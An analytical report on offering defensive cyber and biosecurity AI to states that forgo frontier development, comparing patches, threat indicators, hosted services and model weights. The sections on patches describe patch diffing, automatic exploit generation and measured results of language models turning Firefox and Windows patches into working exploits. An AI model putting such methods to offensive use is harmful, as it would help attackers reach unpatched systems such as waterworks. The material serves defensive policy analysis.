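# Sharing defensive cyber and biosecurity AI with states that forgo frontier development: results, hosted services or models

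## What states that hold back could be offered, and in what forms

One proposal in international AI governance is to share defensive AI with states that forgo frontier development. A state would agree not to build the most advanced AI, and in return the states that do build it would help protect its computer networks and public health, above all against attackers who use AI. The help could be finished results, access to a system that someone else runs, or the system itself, and much of the difficulty lies in choosing between these.

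A model here is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to carry out tasks such as answering questions or finding errors in software. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes weights as "the parameters that encode a system's core intelligence". Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model and alter it. Some developers let the public download the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own machines and answer requests over a network.

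Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) call the countries whose companies develop them "frontier AI states" in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In January 2025 these were chiefly the United States and China, though companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also trying to develop frontier models. A restraining state is one that has agreed, or might agree, to forgo frontier development.

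### Why hold back, and why ask for protection

Cost is one reason for a state to forgo frontier development. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a projection that a single training run could use as much as $1 billion of computing power by 2027. A middle power might raise the money and still end up well behind the leading developers.

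They also argue that sharing could weaken the incentive to race. States and companies that fear losing a race to powerful AI have a motive to take risks with safety. If the leaders credibly promise to share what they gain, the others have less to lose by falling behind, and a state may do better by cutting its own AI investment and taking its share than by entering a contest with an uncertain outcome. They acknowledge that in some models of AI competition sharing the technology has the opposite effect, because it narrows the gap between leader and laggard, and a laggard that would have stayed out sees a chance of winning and joins in. Which effect prevails presumably depends on what the leaders share. The weights of a strong model might bring a state closer to building a frontier model, but a repair for a hospital's software would not.

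A state that forgoes frontier development can still be attacked with other people's models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards AI smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. They argue that even if defenders can eventually harden all critical computer infrastructure, there will probably be a period when AI can carry out attacks but has not yet done the hardening. They don't estimate how long it would last, and they raise it to show that better defence cannot replace a worldwide halt. This period would be hardest on a state that holds back, because it would have to wait for someone else's models to harden its systems.

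A halt would not remove the danger either. The draft would forbid new training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps usually counted to measure a run's size. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed that mark by mid-2025. Many of those have public weights, and the draft concedes that nobody can feasibly stop people from using them.

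Frontier states could protect themselves as well as the receiver by sharing AI with defensive cyber capabilities, as Dennis and colleagues point out, because an attack on one country's networks can spread to others. As a precedent, they cite the United States sharing space surveillance data with other governments, including China, to prevent satellite collisions. This is a good precedent for cooperation under low trust, but it involves only data about objects in orbit. It gives little indication of whether a state would hand over the instruments that collect the data.

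Useful protection may be harder to offer against biological threats than against cyberattacks. AI can process public-health data to detect the spread of dangerous pathogens, the use Dennis and colleagues have in mind. But Scher and colleagues name biological weapons as a possible example of a technology that is cheap to use offensively and infeasibly difficult to defend against. If they are right, a promise of biological protection is worth less to a state that holds back than a promise of cyber protection, even if the frontier state shares generously.

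### One flaw, three kinds of help

An exploit is code, or a sequence of inputs, that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers never intended. Defenders also write exploits, called proof-of-concept exploits, to show that a flaw is real and to check that a repair works, but attackers can build on the same code.

A patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw. It protects only the machines whose owners install it. A detection signature is a rule that security software uses to recognise a known attack, such as a pattern of bytes in a file. It does not fix the flaw, and an attacker who changes the attack enough can evade it. Signatures are useful mostly because an operator can often add one the same day, while a patch for a machine that runs continuously may have to wait for scheduled maintenance.

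Suppose a state has forgone frontier AI development, and its waterworks control their pumps with a program that doesn't check the length of incoming messages. An attacker sends a message that is too long, the excess overwrites memory that determines what the program does next, and the controller starts running the attacker's commands.

The least a frontier state can share is a defensive output, a finished result without the tool that made it. A company in the frontier state runs its model on the pump software, finds the missing check, writes and tests a patch, and sends it to the restraining state's computer emergency response team (CERT), the national body that handles such incidents. The waterworks install the patch without needing AI chips or AI specialists, and without disclosing anything. But this requires someone abroad to think of examining the pump software and to have a copy. That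 is plausible for a program that thousands of utilities use, but such help will probably never arrive for one that a local contractor wrote for a single city.

With a hosted service, the CERT's engineers upload the pump software to a model that runs on the provider's computers. The model returns a description of the flaw, perhaps with a proof-of-concept exploit and a proposed patch. Because the recipient chooses the target, it can now have the local contractor's program examined. The provider can log each request, refuse some of them and limit how far users may modify the model's behaviour. It may also learn of a flaw in a foreign water system days or weeks before anyone fixes it. The upload doesn't prove that the software belongs to the people who sent it, so the engineers could submit a neighbour's.

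A model transfer gives the restraining state the weights to run in its own facilities. Its utilities' pump software never leaves the country, no outsider sees the questions put to the model, and its engineers can train the model further on the equipment those utilities use, or on a neighbour's. This form also demands the most from the recipient, which has to supply the chips, electricity and staff. Dennis and colleagues argue more generally that AI resources depend on one another, so a large gift of one is worth little without the rest.

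### What the proposals offer

The GovAI report by Dennis and colleagues has the fullest classification of what leading states might share, with three approaches. States could share the resources used to develop AI, namely computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. They could share access to finished systems through ready-made applications, programming interfaces that let other software send requests to a model, or openly released models. Or they could share the proceeds, as cash or as equity in AI companies.

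In this scheme, hosted services and model transfers both count as access, even though hosted services are the most revocable thing a frontier state could give and models the least. A patch doesn't fit well in any category, because it is not an ingredient of AI, access to AI, or money. That omission is understandable in a report mainly about growth and development, where the aim is usually to get people using AI, but patches may be the easiest thing to give for defence.

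The report discusses defensive uses in a few sentences, as a matter of collective security. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a post that summarises the report under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that expanding access to defensive applications likely comes "with fewer downside risks" than other forms of sharing. They don't give an argument for this or specify the kind of access. The report gives some reason to doubt the claim. Dennis and colleagues write that it might be possible to share AI systems while holding back the capabilities most relevant to national security, but that this could be hard to do and could leave the recipient with limited benefits. Both problems arise in cyber defence, because the recipient wants the ability to find flaws, which is also the capability the provider has most reason to hold back.

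*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) had earlier proposed offering states benefits in return for restraint. Its title recalls Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the plan borrows loosely from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons may share in peaceful nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and using measures such as export controls on chips to keep outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burdens of the other two commitments. Members could still develop frontier models under common safety standards, so the plan asks for less than full restraint.

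O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes subsidised access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity for running them, training of local experts, and cash. Recipients would choose from the list according to their needs. Nothing on it is specifically defensive. His one warning about form is that badly designed sharing could let a state break the agreement "but still walk away with shared assets", such as computing hardware and weights. Benefits therefore have to strengthen the recipient without letting it keep such assets if it defects. O'Keefe leaves open how to design benefits that do both.

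The MIRI draft of November 2025 asks for the most restraint. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop everyone, including those two countries, from advancing towards superintelligence. To draw in other countries, Scher and colleagues suggest "benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", but they do not specify there what the security would consist of. It could mean patches or a military guarantee. They give more detail on hardware. Members could keep buying and using AI chips under inspection, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. A state that holds back could therefore keep the hardware to run a defensive model, but whether it would have a good model to run depends on what "security" covers.

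### Whether anyone already makes this trade

Dennis and colleagues describe several existing programmes for sharing AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative includes a commitment to support AI infrastructure in poorer countries and provide access to AI products. The American-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for training and wider access. The US export-credit bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help countries buy American AI. In their account, none is conditional on giving up frontier development. They discuss a ban on building competing models only as a hypothetical clause that could harm the recipient's independence.

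The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" set export terms for countries according to their relations with Washington, and gave them no credit for holding back from frontier AI. It covered advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights in every country. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it placed close allies in one group, states under arms embargo in another and the rest in between. By May 2025 the Trump administration was planning to repeal it. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, comes somewhat closer to offering access in exchange for restraint. It advises the United States to support access to useful AI applications in order "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". The hope is that countries with good applications will feel less need for their own computing power, but they would not have to promise to forgo it.

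Present programmes can show how the forms of help work, but not whether states would forgo frontier development in return. This is also true of company schemes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which give vetted defenders access to strong cyber models. Someone has to offer help on the condition that states hold back before anyone can learn whether they will accept.

### Four questions for every form

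The worries in these proposals amount to four questions, which apply to patches, hosted services and model weights alike.

A transfer's offensive spillover is the help it gives attackers, including the recipient's own and third parties who steal or intercept what the frontier state sends. Every form of transfer has some. A patch shows where the flaw was, a hosted model may answer a question about somebody else's software, and weights can leak. Dennis and colleagues add that, under some modes of access, nobody can practically restrict or recall a capability once it has spread. Only the additional help matters, so handing over a model changes little if an equally strong open-weight model is free to download.

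A recipient's autonomy depends on who decides what to protect and who gets to see the weak spots. Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside influence. A state that forgoes frontier development has already traded away part of its capacity to develop technology, so it has more reason to guard its capacity to adopt and regulate it. A clause obliging the state to use only the provider's cloud would weaken that capacity too.

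Signatures and models both lose value as attackers find new flaws, so somebody also has to decide when to issue updates and what goes into them. Under the MIRI draft, a state that received a model could make only small changes on its own authority. Further training of an existing model counts as a training run, and any run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that amount in about a week. Above 10^23 operations, the draft forbids further training unless its technical body grants an exemption.

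A cutoff happens when someone other than the recipient ends or suspends the help. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country could build its public services on foreign AI, and the frontier state could then threaten to revoke access unless the country adopts certain policies. Providers already choose their customers by country. In January 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, including China, Russia and Iran. The threat is worse for a state that holds back than for an ordinary customer, because it has given up the fallback of building its own models.

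The forms differ in what the recipient keeps if the provider cuts it off. Patches that a waterworks has already installed go on working after the supply of new ones ends, while a hosted service can stop within the hour. Model weights held in the recipient's own building keep running unless the chips have an off switch. The MIRI draft says inspectors' methods may include remote deactivation by an executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China. To the recipient, such a switch looks like another form of the same dependence, but it may be the provider's only remaining way to deal with the defector O'Keefe describes, who breaks the agreement and keeps the model.

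## Sharing threat indicators, detection signatures and alerts

Governments and companies already exchange millions of threat indicators, one kind of defensive output. A threat indicator is a sign of an attack that a machine can check for. Common examples are the address of a server the attackers use and a file's fingerprint, a short string of characters that software computes from the file's contents. Auditors have followed the US government's exchange for years, so this kind of help can be judged by its record.

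### From one attack to other people's networks

Suppose the attack on the pump controllers from the earlier example first hits a utility in the frontier state. An analyst there notes the address the malicious messages came from and takes the fingerprint of a program the intruders left behind. She enters both in a record in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a language with fixed fields for the sign, the kind of attack it points to and the date from which it applies. Jin, Kim and colleagues call STIX the de facto standard format in *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence*. Because the fields are fixed, the recipient's software can read the record without anyone retyping it.

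The analyst sends the record over TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), a standard for passing such records between computers. Before sending it, the analyst adds a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, whose colours set how far recipients may share the record. Red restricts it to the people who receive it directly, and clear lets them publish it. The label does not technically prevent sharing, so a recipient can still forward a red record.

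The restraining state's CERT enters the record into a tool that collects activity logs from many machines. The US Treasury's security team works this way, according to the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). The team searches past logs for traces of each indicator, which can reveal an intruder who broke in before the warning arrived. The waterworks can also load the address into a firewall to block traffic from it.

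AI could do much of the slow work in this process. A model could read the intruders' program and draft a detection signature for it, or recognise that four hundred alerts come from a single intrusion and pick out the few that an engineer should check immediately. Officials at the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told the inspectors that handling more threat information requires better analytical tools and more analysts. The inspectors record little use of AI so far. Their one example is a coordination centre for the intelligence agencies, which improved its sharing system partly so that it could add AI and machine learning.

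A signature for the intruders' program works on any network, so a model in the frontier state can write it once for every recipient. Deciding which alerts matter is harder to do for another state, because it requires knowing what the recipient's network contains. A foreign provider that only sends indicators doesn't know whether the waterworks own the pump in question. Unless the recipient discloses that, it has to judge the alerts itself, with its own staff or model.

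### One centre, or a server for each member

Participants in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), send indicators to CISA, which removes the sender's identity and passes them on automatically, free of charge. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, describes three collections: one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for non-federal bodies that sign a further agreement. CISA expects its federal clients to follow the sharing labels.

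The AIS community includes foreign government partners, so a restraining state could get this kind of help without anyone building a new system. The state would receive whatever CISA put in the collections open to it.

MISP is open-source software for sharing threat indicators, and each member can run it on its own server. NATO is among its users. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, 2018) describes a peer-to-peer design in which any member can produce, consume or comment on records, and records can pass from one server to the next. The member who enters a record chooses how widely to share it, from its own organisation alone to every connected community, and can limit it to a named group. An administrator can also manually select which records to accept from a connected server. When a member's detection software finds an indicator, it can send back a report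 that the indicator has appeared again, called a sighting, so other members know the attack is still under way.

If the United States closed AIS, participants would lose both the threat data it supplies and the system that delivers it. If a frontier state left a MISP community, the remaining members would keep the software, their records and their connections with one another. They might still lose most of the new data, because a few contributors tend to supply most of it.

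### What the audits and studies measured

DHS OIG's yearly figures for AIS vary widely. They include defensive measures, such as a rule for blocking an attack, as well as indicators.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
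| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The totals collapsed in 2022 after one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million records left. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* attributes the agency's withdrawal to security concerns. Most of the 2024 recovery also came from one contributor, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and passed on its customers' data. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the public collection would have held about 545,000 records, compared with about 514,000 the year before. The totals combine the collections, so a record in two of them probably counts twice.

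Several agencies took in only a small part of this. The Intelligence Community OIG reports that the total available rose almost tenfold between 2023 and 2024, while the Justice Department's intake fell from 184,310 records to 123,172. The intelligence agencies' coordination centre took in almost 6,000. Treasury's security team chose not to connect to AIS and got the indicators through a commercial aggregator instead. CISA officials told DHS OIG that participants worry less about volume than about picking out what is relevant to their sector.

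The two reports seem to disagree on timeliness, but both can be right. DHS OIG examined 34 unclassified records and judged them timely, while Treasury's security team said that CISA's information had reached it several weeks or months after the attackers were active. The inspectors count sharing as timely if it happens in real time or "as quickly as operationally possible", so an agency can meet that standard by promptly passing on something it learned late. Such information is of little help to a waterworks that the attackers reached a month earlier.

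Agencies have also complained about accuracy. The Commerce Department found that many AIS records lacked the context to show whether they were still relevant, and in May 2023 the Defense Intelligence Agency could not act on another agency's information because the information was wrong. An earlier audit, DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed Improve Information Sharing under Cybersecurity Act 2015*, had already found limited progress on quality. CISA now attaches its own opinion score to each record so that participants can filter out likely false alarms. Neither of the 2025 reports measures the number of false alarms. The users who spoke to the auditors called AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants they approached had answered, and none was a federal agency.

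Most indicators appear in only one supplier's feed, since sensors in different places catch different attacks. A state that relies on a single supplier will miss much of what others detect, even if that supplier shares everything it has.

There is better evidence that a warning helps once it gets through. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, built programs containing unique network addresses, submitted the programs for analysis, and watched for the addresses as security vendors shared the information. When the information spread, the threat was almost always disrupted. But some vendors passed on only part of what they extracted, which made the whole network less useful.

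### Why members take more than they give

Members can use a sharing community heavily without contributing to it. Gillard, Percia David and colleagues (2022) studied the MISP community that Luxembourg's incident response centre runs in *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats*. By February 2022 it had 1,908 member organisations, and 1,423 of them, about 75%, had shared nothing with the wider community. Ten organisations had supplied two thirds of its 39,639 threat reports. The researchers could not see exchanges inside private groups, so some of the 1,423 may have been sharing there.

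Everyone in the community benefits from a shared record whether or not they contribute, but the contributor has to prepare it and may reveal to competitors, customers or regulators that someone broke in. Justice Department officials told the inspectors that some companies expect business or regulatory trouble if they cooperate with law enforcement, and that some fear breaking antitrust law by sharing. Other members have little to share. Some federal agencies said they lacked the maturity to produce indicators that the broader community would value, and the same is presumably true of many small utilities.

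Gillard and colleagues also find that members completed threat reports faster when the community had more organisations. In their regression, 10% more organisations is associated with roughly 3% less time per report, other factors held equal. They don't claim that size caused the difference. Organisations joined at an almost constant rate and the regression has no separate term for time, so better software or more experienced staff over those years could account for part of it.

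MISP tries to discourage free-riding by immediately showing members who enter an indicator whether it matches anything others have entered, and so whether the same attackers have struck elsewhere. Iklody and colleagues call this a major incentive. In January 2018, their community held about 1.05 million indicators and related details, with 260,896 such matches.

Another approach is to grade the quality of what members contribute. Counting records rewards anyone who uploads junk. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) notes that some members contribute indicators too stale to use, and a count would not identify them as free riders. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) proposes scoring indicators by quality with the help of machine learning, and reports that this exposes low-quality contributors whom a measure of volume misses.

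A restraining state would receive indicators in exchange for forgoing frontier development, so the deal would allow it to take more than it gives. The frontier state could still reasonably ask for sightings in return, which take little effort to send and help everyone tell current indicators from outdated ones. But sightings would also show the frontier state where the recipient was under attack, which the recipient might not want to reveal.

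### A law that keeps expiring

The United States addresses companies' reluctance to share mainly through legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share indicators under its rules, and requires them to remove personal information not directly related to the threat. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law and protects the confidentiality of commercial information that companies give the government.

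Congress authorized the Act for ten years. It lapsed when the government shut down on 1 October 2025, and the agreement that ended the shutdown revived it until 30 January 2026. After a second brief lapse, President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February that lasted until the end of September. Another stopgap keeps the Act in force until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

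The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add provisions on AI used strictly for cybersecurity. Thirty-five business associations want the final bill to keep the extension. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns. As of 17 November, the future of the whole defence bill was uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

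It is unclear how much sharing would stop if the Act expired permanently. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the 2025 lapse had limited effect on sharing, but that lapse was short and most companies expected Congress to end it, so it is a poor test of permanent expiry. Industry associations argue that another lapse would put at risk Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse in which companies and agencies find and patch flaws together, though they want the law renewed and so have reason to stress the danger. CISA officials told DHS OIG that volumes would probably fall after expiry, and that they would then have to consider whether AIS was still worth its running cost of about $1 million a month.

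The effects would reach beyond the United States. After Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into American telecommunications networks, the response led to information-sharing with 80 other countries the group had also targeted. Wiley Rein credits the Act with making that response stronger. A foreign government that relies on such warnings therefore depends on a law it has no say in renewing.

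### What an indicator gives away

An ordinary indicator, such as the address of a server that another attacker used, does little to help someone break into a system. US law defines indicators more broadly, to include methods of defeating security controls and exploiting vulnerabilities. An indicator that describes such a method can reveal more, closer to what a patch reveals about the flaw it fixes.

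The sender usually has more to lose. An attacker who obtains the feed may find his own server's address in it and realise that someone has noticed him. Often that does no harm, because blocking the address would have forced him to move anyway. It does harm if defenders were still secretly watching him, or if only one victim or one informant could have supplied the address. An attacker could also use Galloway and colleagues' method, putting a different address in each copy of his program and learning from the traffic which copy defenders had found.

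Classifying indicators protects their source but makes them less useful. Treasury officials said that information from other agencies typically arrived classified, which greatly reduced its operational value, and often lacked context once declassified. CISA shared 2,315 classified records with a few infrastructure operators in 2023 but none in 2024, after concluding that sharing them cost more in technology and staff than the assumed successes justified.

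False indicators create a different risk, because a recipient that automatically blocks listed addresses will also block wrongly listed ones. Iklody and colleagues describe how an attacker may give up an address, which the internet provider may then assign to an ordinary customer. Every firewall with the old record will keep blocking that customer. An indicator can also be a legitimate file that was part of a malicious program. Someone who took over a trusted member's server could deliberately list the address of a hospital or a payment system.

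The community described by Iklody and colleagues had recorded 10,219 sightings by early 2018, including 30 confirmed false positives. These figures don't show the error rate, because they count only mistakes that someone noticed and confirmed. A cautious recipient can set new indicators to raise an alert and let a person decide whether to block, though this causes some delay. Automatic software updates carry a similar danger on a larger scale.

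### What the recipient keeps, and for how long

A state that receives indicators stays fairly independent of the sender. Its engineers can read each record, test it against old logs, reject it or keep a copy, and the sender learns nothing about their network unless they report back. But the engineers cannot see what the sender has left out. A frontier state is unlikely to share signatures for its own intelligence services' hacking tools, and it will probably look first for the attackers who threaten it. The recipient could reduce this problem by taking indicators from both Washington and Beijing, since each has a motive to expose the other's hackers.

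Keeping a copy is also worth less than it sounds, because indicators go out of date. Iklody and colleagues propose a formula that lets software discount them with age:

score = base × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

The base, between 0 and 100, reflects how much the recipient trusts the source and the labels on the record. The time since the last sighting is t, and τ is the age at which the indicator becomes worthless. The number δ sets the shape of the decline. With a small δ, the score stays high at first and drops steeply later. Each new sighting resets the score to its base.

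For example, an address with a base score of 80, a life of seven days and a δ of 0.3 still scores 72 after three and a half days, 32 after six days and zero after seven. The seven days are an illustration, and the paper leaves users to set the values from their own data. It uses this curve for addresses because an attacker is likely to keep using one for the first hours, then abandon it as more members block it. File fingerprints tend to stay valid for longer.

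If a frontier state stops sending indicators, the waterworks keep every record they have, and the fingerprint still catches exact copies of the intruders' program. The blocked address, however, may soon be useless. Stopping the indicators therefore cuts the recipient off, though more slowly than switching off a hosted service would. The sender could also cut back without announcing it, by delaying its warnings a few weeks or leaving out the best ones. The recipient would have trouble telling this apart from the ordinary delays that the Treasury's security team already reports.

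## Sharing patches, and what a patch tells an attacker

The patch for the pump controllers adds a check on the length of incoming messages. Once the waterworks install it, the attack fails. But an attacker can obtain the update, compare the program before and after, and find the new check. He then knows roughly what to send to a waterworks that hasn't installed the update. Security researchers call this comparison patch diffing. It works even without the source code, the text that programmers write, because tools can compare the finished programs that customers install.

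A flaw with no patch yet is a zero-day. Once a patch is public, the flaw becomes an N-day, and attackers can still use it against machines that lack the update. Sending a restraining state a patch that is already public gives attackers no new information. Offensive spillover comes from sharing a patch early, because the recipient can study it while others are still exposed. It can also come from sharing a private fix for less common software. If a neighbouring state's waterworks run the same contractor's program, the recipient learns from the fix how to attack them.

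### Five Microsoft patches in 2008

Skilled people had been diffing patches by hand for years. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) showed that software could do much of the work. The task was to find an input that makes the old program break a safety rule but that the patched program handles safely. Many patches add a missing check, so an input that fails the new check is a good candidate. The system located the added checks, used a mathematical solver to look for such an input, and ran the old program on it to see whether it did any harm.

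Brumley and colleagues' method for generating exploits from patches succeeded on all five Microsoft programs they tried, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. At the time, it took about a day for 80% of the machines researchers observed to even check Windows Update for a new patch. Brumley and colleagues concluded that anyone who has a patch should be assumed to have an exploit too.

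Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called this overstated, because the "exploits" were not working exploits and the method automated only one of many steps. The objection was fair, since Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke the safety rule as an exploit, and some of theirs at first only crashed the program. The method also missed patches that fix a flaw without adding a check. A crash proves that someone has found the flaw, but taking control of the machine is harder, and more recent experiments measure the two separately.

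### Firefox and Windows in 2026

Attackers used to need weeks to turn a patch into a working exploit. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how far Anthropic's Claude models shorten that time. The strongest model tested, Claude Mythos Preview, was not one of the company's public models.

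The researchers started with 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Each model received the source code change, the component's name, the severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access, and the researchers had removed the developers' own test for the flaw. A crash counted only if it occurred in the old version but not the new one. A working exploit had to read a secret from a file that the engine is supposed to keep out of reach.

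The other test used 21 flaws that Microsoft patched in January and February 2026 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from the unpatched and patched programs, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public notices. To succeed fully, a model had to start as an ordinary user and gain complete control of the machine. Each model had three attempts at each flaw.

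| Flaws for which the model produced | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| a Firefox crash (of 18) | 11 | 14 |
| a working Firefox exploit (of 18) | 2 | 8 |
| a Windows crash (of 21) | 15 | 18 |
| full control of Windows (of 21) | 0 | 8 |

Opus 4.5, an older model, managed only two of the Firefox crashes. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each built one working Firefox exploit. On Windows, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each reached 13 crashes, but only Mythos Preview gained full control. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. When the researchers repeated the Firefox crash test 50 times per flaw, it succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one.

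Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes, its first working exploit in just under an hour, and all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. On Windows, it produced its first crash in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200 in usage fees. The eight full Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. According to OKdiario's *Más de 1.100 fallos en un solo parche de Windows* (2026), the study's chart shows the last one finished at 17.8 hours.

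Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one rated unlikely. A restraining state that used these ratings to decide which patches could wait would have been poorly protected against Mythos Preview.

These numbers come from laboratory tests under conditions that favoured the models. The Firefox engine ran outside the full browser, where exploiting the engine is usually only the first step in a longer attack. All the Windows flaws require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine, so he would need another way in. The times are the fastest of three attempts and leave out about two hours spent preparing the Windows files. The public models ran with their safeguards off. The tests did not include finding victims, delivering the exploit or avoiding detection.

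Anthropic also tested only its own models, so the study cannot show what attackers could do with other developers' models. Mythos Preview failed to build a full exploit for 10 of the Firefox flaws and 13 of the Windows flaws, but this gives defenders limited reassurance because an attacker can choose the flaws that work. The study gives good evidence that the slowest expert step can now take hours, but much weaker evidence about how soon a real campaign would follow.

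### Fixes that appear before the announcement

In open-source projects, where anyone can read the code, the fix is often public before the warning. In *Pocevolve*, Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) retrieved fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub for 26,803 CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known flaws. In 97.1% of cases, the developers had committed the fix before the catalogue entry appeared. The median gap was 18 days and the mean 147, so a minority of fixes were public long before anyone announced the flaw.

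An attacker who watches the code during this time can learn about a flaw before the waterworks know to update. The numbers apply only to flaws whose entries link to a fix on GitHub, which make up less than a tenth of the catalogue, and provide little evidence about commercial software such as Windows.

Tran and colleagues then built PoCEvolve, a system that generates a proof-of-concept exploit from a fix and the surrounding code, without a report describing the flaw. A language model infers what the fix was for and tries to trigger the flaw. When attempts fail, the system has the model analyse them and uses the analysis to rewrite the model's instructions. The team ran PoCEvolve on 190 flaws in JavaScript packages, using the small GPT-4o-mini and the newer Qwen3.7-Plus. For comparison, they tried each model alone and with PoCGEN, an earlier tool that adds program analysis.

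| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 19.5% | 77.9% |
| Model with rewritten instructions | 28.4% | 85.3% |
| PoCGEN | 48.4% | 64.2% |
| PoCGEN with rewritten instructions | 58.4% | 79.5% |

Rewriting the instructions improved the results every time, but the choice of model mattered more. Qwen3.7-Plus with no special tools beat GPT-4o-mini's best result, and the program analysis that had helped GPT-4o-mini worsened the results for Qwen3.7-Plus. With rewritten instructions, the average cost per flaw ranged from $0.03 to $0.25, and the average time from six to 53 minutes.

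These success rates probably overstate how often the system would succeed with a new fix, because many of the flaws are years old and exploits for them may have been in the models' training data. Tran and colleagues answer that the methods they compare against would benefit equally. That would keep the comparison fair, but the rates themselves could still be too high. The exploits are also simpler than those in Anthropic's study. Almost a third of the flaws only let an attacker stall a program by giving it specially crafted text.

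### What a three-day delay costs

Suppose a software company in a frontier state releases a patch, and two restraining states run the same number of machines with the flaw. One state receives the patch at once and the other three days later. An attacker also obtains the patch and has a working exploit 12 hours after release. In both states, installation starts when the patch arrives and follows an exponential curve that reaches 90% of machines in seven days.

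The share of machines still unpatched t days after the patch arrives is e^(−λt). For 10% to remain after seven days, λ must be ln(10)/7, or about 0.33 per day. A machine is exposed if it lacks the patch while the exploit exists, so adding up the unpatched share from half a day onwards gives the average number of exposed days per machine. For the state served at once:

∫ from 0.5 to ∞ of e^(−λt) dt = e^(−0.5λ)/λ ≈ 2.6

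In the other state, every machine is exposed from the moment the exploit exists until the patch arrives, which is 2.5 days. Installation then begins:

(3 − 0.5) + ∫ from 3 to ∞ of e^(−λ(t−3)) dt = 2.5 + 1/λ ≈ 5.5

A three-day delay more than doubles the exposure. With 100,000 machines, it adds almost 300,000 machine-days on which an attack could succeed. The delay would barely have mattered when exploits took a month, because nearly every machine would have had the patch by then. Each state would have had less than 0.001 exposed days per machine.

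The calculation assumes that the attacker has no exploit before the release, that the patch works immediately, and that nothing else protects the machines. It also assumes that every machine eventually gets the patch, but a controller that nobody updates stays exposed for as long as it is in use. The calculation measures exposure and doesn't predict how many machines the attacker would break into.

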